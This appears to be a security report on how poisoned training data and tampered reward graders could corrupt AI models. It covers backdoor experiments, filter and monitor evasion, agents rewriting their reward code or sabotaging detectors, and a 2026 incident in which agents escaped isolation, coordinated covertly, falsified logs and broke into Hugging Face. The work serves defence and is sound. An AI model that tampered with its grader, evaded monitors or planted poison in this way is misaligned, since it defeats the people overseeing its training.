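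In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 malicious documents in the pretraining data created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic measured success by how random the text became. Anthropic notes that many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write vulnerable code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning for the task. The result therefore shows that very little poisoned data can create a simple backdoor, but not that 250 documents could create a secret loyalty.

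The smallest number of poisoned examples comes from an attack on a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful requests. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers on sets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, with three runs for each setting. At all three sizes, 32 poisoned examples made the classifier pass nearly every harmful request that contained the trigger. When they repeated the test with the data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, 32 examples worked on 67 of 100 requests and 128 worked on all 100, though each figure comes from a single run. The internal classifiers remained about as resistant to other attacks, so people testing them would probably not have noticed the poisoning.

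Reward models learn from labelled examples in much the same way, and their datasets can be of similar size. Bowers and colleagues didn't test a reward model, so their result doesn't show that 32 false labels would corrupt one. But it is a good reason to protect a grader's training data as well as the grader itself is protected. They advise companies to restrict who can access a classifier's training data, and that advice should extend to any monitor trained on examples.

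### How many items to read

The simplest monitor is a person who reads random items from the dataset. Let f be the share of items that are poisoned and r the chance that the reader recognises a poisoned item. Each item read then has a chance f × r of exposing the attack, and the chance that n items expose nothing is

(1 − f × r)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f × r). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small,

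n ≈ 3 / (f × r).

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical case with 0.5% poison and to the amounts of poison used in the experiments. The last row assumes a pretraining corpus of a billion documents.

| Poisoned items | Share of the set | Items to read if r = 100% | Items to read if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, Wu and colleagues | 10% | 30 | 300 |
| 200 tasks in about 10,000, Guo and colleagues | 2% | 150 | 1,500 |
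| Hypothetical case | 0.5% | 600 | 6,000 |
| 32 examples in 33,000, Bowers and colleagues | 0.1% | 3,100 | 31,000 |
| 250 documents in a billion | 0.000025% | 12 million | 120 million |

Someone who read 150 of the tasks in the experiment by Guo and colleagues would probably have found the attack, because the poisoned prompts look very different from ordinary exercises. The attack was stealthy only in that benchmark scores didn't reveal it. For the classifier, a reader who recognised one poisoned example in ten would need to read nearly the whole dataset. Reading 33,000 examples at a minute each would take one person 550 hours, or about 14 working weeks. A language model could read them all in far less time, so developers have little reason to rely on samples for datasets of that size.

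The pretraining corpus is harder to check by hand. Reading 12 million documents at a minute each would take one person 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. An automated reader could do it, but the figure holds only if the reader recognises every poisoned document it sees.

The value of r is the weakest part of the calculation. A figure of 10% could mean that one poisoned item in ten contains an obvious clue, in which case reading more items helps. It could also mean that there is a 10% chance that reviewers understand this type of attack at all. In that case, reading more items can't raise the chance of detection above 10%, because reviewers who don't understand the attack will miss every poisoned item.

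A developer can read less by choosing which items to check. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons are poisoned, and some method ranks all the comparisons by how suspicious they look. If half of the poisoned comparisons are among the 5,000 most suspicious, 5% of that group is poisoned. A reader who recognizes every poisoned comparison then needs to check about 60 comparisons from that group, instead of 600 from the whole dataset, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned one.

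In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe one way to produce such a ranking from the reward model's internal activity. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's activity as thousands of features, few of which are active at once. A person can often tell what a feature responds to, and the most relevant one responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Using 32 safety-related features, they scored each comparison by how much safer the preferred answer looked than the rejected one.

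In the comparisons at the bottom of this ranking, the label seems to favour the less safe answer. When Shi and colleagues removed a small number of them and retrained the reward model, its safety score improved. A monitor would do better to send these comparisons to a reviewer than remove them, since an honest labeller may have had a good reason for the choice. The method also depends on knowing in advance which subject to check, as a ranking by safety would not reveal labels that favour a cloud company. Shi and colleagues' poisoning tests also showed that the ranking helps an attacker choose which labels to alter, so developers should restrict access to it.

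### Filters and their error rates

A content filter is a program that examines every item and removes those it classifies as poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne use the result by Souly and colleagues to estimate how accurate a filter for pretraining data would have to be. The 250 documents averaged 1,150 tokens, which makes about 287,000 poisoned tokens. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would use 100 trillion tokens. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned tokens, only one in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to plant

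287,000 / 0.001 = 287 million tokens.

That is 0.00029% of the corpus. With a filter that catches 99%, she needs 29 million tokens, or 0.000029%.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model of this size. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, so Banerjee and Aarne extrapolate by a factor of almost 400. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant across the sizes tested, and Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned malicious behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. The extrapolation is therefore reasonable as a warning, but the exact figures are very uncertain.

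False alarms make the task harder. Banerjee and Aarne assume there are none, but note that real filters would remove a significant amount of good data. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean tokens, it would remove 100 billion of them. Only about one flagged token in 350 would belong to the attack, so people checking the flags would spend nearly all their time on harmless text.

Filters could work much better on post-training data, where the datasets are smaller. To get 200 poisoned tasks past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, an attacker would have to submit 200,000, many times the size of the datasets that Guo and colleagues used. If the filter caught only 90%, she would still have to submit 2,000. Those would make up about a sixth of the combined set if she added them to 10,000 clean tasks, and a brief look at the data would probably expose her. But an insider who can run the filter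 herself can discard every item it catches and submit only the rest, so these catch rates would not apply to her. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data because they worry more about the public internet than about their own staff.

Two common filters failed badly in experiments by Wu and colleagues. The first flagged awkward text, on the theory that poisoned prompts read less naturally than clean ones. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean items, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned items in one dataset and none in the other two. The second flagged examples whose answers a model still predicted poorly after Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the poisoned data. It gave almost every poisoned example a lower suspicion score than the clean ones, because the model had already learned the backdoor and predicted those answers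 easily.

For the second failure, Wu and colleagues report the filter's AUROC, which is the chance that a random poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The filter scored 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other two, so reversing its rule would have separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help. Since a developer doesn't know beforehand which direction is right, it would be sensible to examine both unusually predictable and unusually surprising items, although an attacker who knew this could create poisoned examples that are neither.

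Some poisoned data passes even filters designed to detect that specific kind of poisoning. One reason may be that an item's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor when they trained a model on it alone, yet create a reliable one when they mixed it with clean data for the same task. The clean examples let the model learn that the trigger distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless. The developer should repeat the test with the batch mixed into the data planned for the real run.

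Developers also have to protect the filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe two attacks on them. In one, an insider replaces a good filter with a less accurate one. In the other, the insider interferes with the filter's development, for example by poisoning its training data, so that the approved version is already unreliable. Checking the filter's digest would reveal the first attack but not the second, because in the second the file that runs is the one reviewers approved.

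### Planted samples

A developer can test a filter by feeding it known-malicious samples that it should catch, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. If these samples get through, the filter may have been compromised by either of the two attacks. The test should run regularly because a filter that passes once may later change.

Developers can also use planted samples to estimate r, the share of poisoned items that reviewers catch, for the sampling formula. If a developer secretly adds 30 poisoned items to the review queue and reviewers catch all 30, the developer can be about 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of items of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 planted items and no misses. If reviewers catch only 6 of 30, r is about 20%, and the developer needs a sample about five times as large as it would if reviewers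 caught every poisoned item.

These estimates apply only to attacks that resemble the planted ones. An attacker with a new method, or one who has seen the test items, may face a much lower r. People who don't run the filters should therefore write the planted samples, and they should include examples from recent attack research. They also have to make sure the samples never reach the model. A safe way is to plant them only in a copy of the data that goes to the reviewers, and to train on the original.

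The same idea works for rewards. Someone could add a small bonus for a chosen trait to a copy of the score log and see whether the monitoring team notices. This would be a harder test than suddenly changing every score, and closer to what a careful tamperer would do.

### Watching the scores

To detect changes in a grader, a developer can keep a fixed set of reference answers with their approved scores, and have the grader score them again every day and after every update. If the grader is a program, any difference in the scores means that the program, its settings or its environment has changed. If it is a reward model, it should return almost the same scores each time. If the sign of the reward were reversed, as happened by accident at OpenAI in 2019, the next check would detect it, provided the check used the final reward and not just the grader's raw output.

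A language model that applies a rubric may give the same answer slightly different scores on different days. Suppose those scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the averages on two days, over 1,000 reference answers, then has a standard error of

0.2 × √2 / √1,000 ≈ 0.009.

A shift of 0.03 in the average would be more than three standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. This check is especially useful when another company hosts the grading model, because it may reveal that the host has changed the model's weights without changing its name. The developer should compare each result with the approved scores instead of the previous day's, because otherwise a tamperer could change the grader a little at a time without being noticed.

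Reference answers reveal a change to the grader only if it affects their scores. If someone alters the grader to give a bonus for mentioning one company, and none of the 1,000 reference answers mentions it, their scores stay the same. The set should therefore include matched pairs, in which the same answer appears with and without a particular name, political view or writing style. The developer should also keep the set secret and replace part of it from time to time. Someone who knew the reference answers could alter the grader to detect them and score them as before, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

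Another way to find a hidden bonus is to have a second, independent grader score a sample of the same rollouts. Honest graders disagree often, as the mathematics checkers described earlier did on half of the answers in one comparison, so a high rate of disagreement is not by itself suspicious. The important question is whether the disagreement follows a pattern. Suppose the gap between two graders' scores varies from one answer to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3, and somebody has added a bonus of 0.05 to answers that mention her company. For that bonus to amount to three standard errors, the developer needs about

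(3 × 0.3 / 0.05)² = 324

answers that mention the company, as well as a much larger number that don't.

The investigator has to know which name to test. If she tests 2,000 names, the top of Banerjee's range for possible principals, a threshold of three standard errors would produce about five false alarms by chance. Raising the threshold to 4.2 would reduce the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%, but she would then need around 635 answers for each name. A long training run could supply that many for well-known companies and politicians, but perhaps not for obscure ones.

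The cost is modest. At the prices Plesner and colleagues estimated for medical tasks, grading 1% of the 41 million rollouts in the hypothetical run described earlier would cost about $185 with the cheap Gemma model or about $54,500 with Claude Opus 4.6, though long agent rollouts would cost more. Getting an independent grader is harder. Two reward models that learned from the same vendor's labels would share any bias in those labels, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring. The second grader should be trained from a different base model on different data, and different employees should control it.

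Developers already track the average reward during training, and could easily track the spread of scores and each reward component too. Large, sudden changes are easy to spot, but a small bonus on rare prompts is almost impossible to see in the average. A bonus of 0.05 on 0.5% of prompts raises the average by at most 0.00025. With 4,096 rollouts per step and a standard deviation of 0.4, chance alone moves the average by about 0.006, or 25 times as much. The developer would have to combine more than 5,600 steps to see the bonus clearly, and over that many steps the model's improvement would change the average far more than the bonus does.

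The distributions are more informative when the developer splits them up. It could look at scores on politics, medicine and software separately, or compare each component before and after a new grader version. It could also examine lone passes, which are rollouts that pass when every other attempt at the same question fails. A false pass affects training most in these cases. Most lone passes will be real successes on hard questions, but a few may come from a false score or from an agent that interfered with its tests. There should be few enough for a second grader to check them all.

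### Anthropic's review of its data and rewards

Anthropic no longer routinely reviews samples of post-training data and rewards, which was a broad check of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the review looked for "egregious inconsistencies" with Claude's constitution that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic was moderately confident that it would achieve the goal by 1 October 2026.

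Neither the review nor a later repeat of it found anything that existing reviews had missed. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal and said it would spend more time considering which goals do most for alignment.

By the sampling formula, reviewers who read n random items and find no poison can be 95% confident that the poisoned share is below about 3/(n × r), where r is the fraction of poisoned items they would recognise. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the sample size. If it was 10,000 items from a dataset of one million, and reviewers recognised every poisoned item they read, the share would be below about 0.03%. The dataset could still contain about 300 poisoned items, more than Guo and colleagues needed. If reviewers recognised only one poisoned item in ten, it could contain about 3,000. A clean result would still be good evidence against widespread, obvious faults, such as a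 rubric that plainly rewards deception.

The new review is much weaker evidence against deliberate tampering. A tamperer would avoid egregious conflicts with the constitution, and a reward bonus for favoring one company may look like an ordinary preference for good products. The new review agreed with the existing ones, but two reviews can agree because they miss the same problems, which is more likely if both judge one item at a time or both rely on Claude. A Claude reviewer with a secret loyalty might pass the items that created that loyalty.

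Anthropic's decision is understandable if the review took up time that its staff could spend on better checks. But the company could have learned more by adding planted samples before stopping the review. If reviewers had caught most of them, finding nothing else would have been reassuring, and if they had missed them, Anthropic would have had a reason to improve the review. A regular random check may also deter insiders even if it never finds anything, because they can't know which items somebody will read. The company loses that benefit when it announces that the checks have stopped.

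Anthropic reports that it used deliberately misaligned models to test its alignment arguments, though less extensively than it had intended. Those tests can show whether evaluators would notice a misaligned model after training, but not whether reviewers would notice the data or rewards that made it misaligned.

### An audit for a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic, described by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could discover what a model's training had taught it to pursue. To create a reward-seeking model for the test, the researchers first trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to favour certain pointless features in an answer. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested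 that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed to discover the objective.

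Access to the data was valuable because the data contained the documents about reward models. An auditor who noticed an odd habit in the model's answers, or a feature that responded to mentions of reward models, could search the data and find text that described the habit. Without the data, she would have had little way to confirm where the habit came from.

The three successful teams had the weights as well as the data, so the experiment can't show how much of their success was due to the data. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome. The outcome does fit the results of Lamerton and Roger, who also found training data far more revealing than a model's answers.

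Both experiments were fairly favourable to auditors who could read the data, because the text contained the evidence. If a tamperer had altered only the scores, auditors would also need the component scores and grader versions to look for traits that were rewarded more than they should have been.

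## Keeping AI agents from altering their own scoring

An AI agent in training can often read files, run commands and write code, sometimes on a machine connected to the one that will score it. It can misbehave in three ways, and each needs a different defence.

An agent asked to write a sorting program might notice that the tests use only short lists, and write code that fails on long ones. This exploits a flaw in the grader without changing the grader, so it is not tampering under the definition given earlier. The agent might instead tamper by editing the test file or falsifying the record of what it did, which alters the grader or its inputs. If the developer employs the agent as a programmer, it might also tamper with a grader that will later be used to train its successor.

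Exploitation can still be serious. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes an agent whose training task was to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent used a flaw in the set-up to reach the original library, copied it into its submission and earned a positive reward. It broke through a barrier but didn't tamper with the grader, which compared its real submission with the real library. OpenAI calls both this and direct manipulation of graders "reward hacking", so its measurements of cheating don't isolate tampering.

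### When altering the reward pays

In Everitt and colleagues' causal test, an agent has an incentive to tamper if it can change its reward process and that change would increase the reward it observes. They draw each situation as a diagram, with arrows from the agent's actions to the state of the world and from that state to the reward. If the agent can also change the reward rule, a second path runs from its actions through the rule to the reward.

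Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want the agent to earn a = 1 for each diamond and b = −1 for each rock, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip either value itself by standing on a particular square. One diamond and one rock together should earn 0, but an agent that sets both values to +1 earns 2 for them.

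One remedy is to change what the agent maximises. Let Θₜ be the reward rule in force at time t. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which scores each future state Sₜ by the rule in force when it occurs. The modified agent, at time k, maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which scores all future states by the present rule. Later changes to the rule no longer increase this sum directly, but the agent may still have an incentive to influence later rules because they will determine its later actions.

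| Design | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both values to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the present rule and anticipates how a new rule would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses the present rule and plans as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and ends up gathering diamonds |
| Treats the user's feedback as evidence of the intended rule | Visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the feedback is trustworthy, then gathers diamonds |

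The agent that anticipates changes to its reward rule protects the rule from accidents, but it also prevents the user from correcting a wrong rule. The agent that ignores changes allows correction. It has no incentive to tamper with the rule if the rule does not itself affect the world and the reward depends only on the state of the world. For the anticipating agent, the rule must also carry no information about what will happen next. These assumptions can fail, since an agent might change its rule to convince others that it will cooperate, or to learn something from the user's reaction.

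Learning from feedback has a different weakness, which is that the designer must specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants, and a formula that assumes sensible feedback no longer holds if the agent corrupts the feedback. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that predicts what rule the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The designer then doesn't need to specify that relationship, but the prediction can take a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made if the agent had followed that policy.

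The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. They also model an agent that learns while it acts, which is somewhat different from training a language model. GRPO reinforces whatever scored well, so a rollout that raises its own score can teach the model to tamper even if the model had no plan to do so. Developers can get much of the benefit of the present-rule design without changing the model's goals by scoring each rollout with a copy of the grader that they froze beforehand and put out of the model's reach.

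### Evidence of tampering by models

In 2024, the evidence came mainly from contrived experiments. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without that training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate of 0.14%, a training step with 4,096 rollouts would include about six such attempts, and any that succeeded could be reinforced.

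For the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, Anthropic researchers taught a model about possible ways to exploit graders, then trained it on programming tasks from real training environments where those exploits worked. After the model had learned to use them, the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking in other models' training. It tried to weaken that code 12% of the time. The researchers had chosen the environments for their flaws, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary models do this.

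By 2026, developers were finding related behaviour in their own training runs. In one OpenAI task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI later searched its records and found that this kind of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July incident. Most of the cheating it found was simpler, such as looking up answers on public websites. The increase is still worrying because broken tasks are hard to avoid in a large run, and each one may reward an agent for getting round a restriction.

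### Separating the agent from its scorer

A developer can protect the score by giving the agent nothing relevant to alter. Consider an agent that has to repair a calendar program.

The training system starts a new virtual machine that contains the program and a description of the fault, but no reference answers, scoring code or official tests. The agent can write its own tests, but it can't read or edit the ones that count. This protection is weaker if the machine can reach a shared service, such as a server that supplies software packages, because agents may use the service to communicate or as a way out. Large numbers of agents make this more likely. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one finds it is

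1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

That agent could then tell the others through the shared service.

When the agent stops, the training system freezes the agent's machine and copies out only the repaired program. Freezing prevents any process the agent left running from changing the files during scoring. The training system should read the disk from outside the machine, because the agent may have replaced the software that lists or copies files. The copied program may still contain hostile code.

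A separate machine then loads the approved grader and scores the program. The grader has to run the program to test it, so the developer needs a second barrier, a disposable sandbox where the program receives only a test input, such as a date, and returns a result. The grader compares that result with the expected answer somewhere the program can't reach. This stops the program from altering the tests, as it could have done in the textbook grader described earlier, but the program can still exploit weak tests. Training also gradually reveals information about hidden tests, because it reinforces programs that happen to pass them. The developer can check for this with a different set of tests that it never uses in training.

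Finally, the grader returns the score in a signed message, just as Anthropic signs traffic between its internal systems. The message includes the rollout's number and the digests of the copied program and the grader. The trainer checks all of these and accepts only one score per rollout. An agent that reached the network then couldn't forge a score or replace its own failing score with another rollout's passing one, but someone who controls the grading machine could still sign a false score.

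Isolation helps less when the grader is a language model, because the grader has to read the agent's output. The agent might add a comment to the repaired program claiming that the program passed every test, or giving the grader instructions. If the comment raises the score, the agent has exploited a flaw in the grader without tampering, because the grader read the real output. The developer can remove comments that the grader doesn't need. It can also take a sample of outputs, delete any text that seems to address the grader, and score them again. If the scores fall, that text was probably influencing the grader.

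### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, which carried out most of the intrusion.

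The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI and found that agents had turned a shared package server into a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack, which used accidentally published login details and previously unknown security flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems.

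Many of these agents had apparently impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to calculate a task's flag without breaking into anything. But they had read about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Groups of agents therefore tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify their transcripts or interfere with the grading. They entered Hugging Face hoping to find records of other runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

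METR concludes that the agents seem to have been motivated mainly by interest in the scorer, more than by a wish to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports METR's explanation, reporting that many agents were still continuing the attack out of interest in the scorer days after they had found the correct flag. However, METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it says those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, though METR says it knows of no important redactions beyond those it describes.

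The check that the agents were trying to fool did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer looked only for the flag, so the agents could have passed much earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores. The causal analysis identifies actions that would increase reward, so it can miss tampering that gains nothing, which an agent may attempt if it is mistaken about its scorer. Isolation can still protect the score, but the agent may do harm while looking for a way to reach the scorer.

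Some attempts to falsify the record worked on a small scale. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) that an agent had made one command appear to run while a different one ran. All the examples METR saw were minor tests, though it could have missed better-hidden ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded what the compromised tools returned. Signatures and chained digests can't reveal entries that were false when written, so the developer needs to record commands separately, outside the agent's machine.

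An agent also replaced the package server's stored copy of a trusted benchmark program with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any evaluation had used the replacement. Evaluations that requested such programs by digest instead of by name would reject a substitute.

The agents' cooperation weakens the earlier argument that a reward-seeking model has no stake in the success of other copies. In this incident, agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would help the group. Many had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or believed that seeing the flag had already disqualified them. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents, which a narrow interest in reward doesn't explain. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

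OpenAI missed earlier warnings. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The company connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July. The agents had written openly about their plans, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

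OpenAI has since added stronger virtual machines and two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It is also making more use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, which could remove much of the motive for such attacks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

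### Agents that help build their successors

An agent that helps write a grader can compromise it even if the grader is isolated from the agent it scores. The agent might leave a flaw that rewards its own objective so that its successor keeps that objective, much as the agent in the grid avoided the user to keep its rule. Reviewers would have trouble telling such a flaw from an ordinary oversight.

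METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Such a deployment would give agents more opportunity to alter a successor's training, though that would be a separate act. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major developers.

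Developers have begun to assess this risk themselves. Anthropic's 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists poisoning the training data of future models as one way a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage to be very low but not negligible. Such assessments depend partly on what access agents have, and agents can acquire access that nobody gave them. In the July incident, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July and obtained credentials for other internal systems. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used this control to change a training run.

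However, agents had already affected training without being asked to. OpenAI trained the research model while the earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. Its later review found rare cases in training where agents used improvised channels to collaborate, and training reinforced this behavior. Notes left by some agents could therefore help others earn reward, and the resulting updates could make the next checkpoint more likely to look for such notes, even if no agent intended to influence a successor.

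Agents can also use material left behind by a different model. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Developers should therefore clear shared storage between runs and replace any keys that agents might have seen.

The most important restriction on research agents is to deny them write access to approved graders, training data and the software that launches major runs. Agents can still propose changes, but human reviewers must approve them, with AI reviewers as an additional check. The developer should also test each proposed grader on stored rollouts that include known cheating, and hide those rollouts from the agent that wrote the grader so that it has less chance to design one that passes the test but keeps a flaw it could exploit.

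If a developer discovers that an agent has been tampering, it will have to find everything that agent changed. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped using the research model and the models derived from it, and moved copies of the affected family to restricted storage. A research agent could also have influenced models that share none of its weights, through a grader, a dataset or a training environment. To find those models, the developer needs provenance records that name the checkpoint that made each change.

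## What weight security protects and what it leaves open

Developers already protect model weights with access limits, approvals and monitoring, and several of these measures would also obstruct someone trying to change a grader. But most weight security is meant to stop people from copying a very large file out of the system, while tampering requires introducing only a small change.

### RAND's five levels

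In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Whom a system at this level should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access controls, an access log, encryption of weights where practical |
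| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, restricted software interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, logs protected in hardware, four independent layers of security |
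| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

RAND's security levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer but leaves out poisoned training data, and it leaves integrity, which it considers important, to other work. A developer that reached SL4 could therefore claim to resist most state attempts to steal its model, but the rating would not support a similar claim about tampering.

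Some measures prevent theft by protecting integrity. SL3 includes frequent comparisons of each system with a clean reference copy, and SL4 requires a record of how all software was built, using the SLSA framework described earlier. These measures would help detect altered system software, but not a biased reward that someone had approved.

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. This gap matters more for tampering than for theft, because tampering with post-training generally requires inside access. A developer at SL2 could have little defense against a dishonest researcher even if it is well defended against ordinary hackers.

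RAND's reasons for concentrating on weights also explain why its approach fits training inputs poorly. Weight files are so large that theft is easier to notice or block, and most people who use the weights don't need to read the whole file. A model's design is much harder to protect, because many researchers need to know it and an engineer could memorise it and leave. Graders are more like the design, because many people have to work with a rubric and a researcher can memorise it.

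### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present a non-profit task force's first draft of requirements for SL5, the highest security level. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to protect the integrity, confidentiality and availability of models, research, inputs and outputs. Inputs are included because an attacker could use them to poison a model or give it a backdoor. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo likewise proposes a national programme against "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage".

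Version 0.1 of the standard contains 43 controls in ten families. They supplement SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Five of the 43 deal with hostile content in data. All data from outside must first enter a staging area physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Automated detectors check it there for poisoning and other attacks, and anything that fails goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The developer keeps examples of the attacks it finds. It also records which version of the detector screened each dataset, so it can rescan old data when the detector improves.

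This procedure would apply to labels from a vendor, but the staging rule doesn't cover a rubric that a researcher writes inside the network. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The standard has no control specifically for graders or rewards.

Its network design could still help protect them. The most capable models stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network where training and inference take place. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. The wider SL5 network is also cut off from the internet, but it allows experiments with code that humans have not fully reviewed, including experiments that AI models design and run.

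If a developer runs its graders inside the enclave, each grading program needs testing and a signature before anyone can use it, which is close to the approval procedure described earlier. If the graders run outside, the model's answers leave the enclave and scores come back. A score is data, so the rule about signed code doesn't apply to it, and a grader that nobody reviewed could determine what the protected model learns. The enclave's boundary would be a good place to reject scores not signed by an approved grader, but the developer would have to add that check.

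The draft has gaps partly because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. Later versions will add more. However, Forethought points out that if safe training requires a record of all training data, companies may need to start building the infrastructure for it well in advance. On that view, tamper-proof records belong in a standard for measures that need long preparation. Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned AI models as a kind of insider but leave specific measures against them to future versions.

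### The controls one by one

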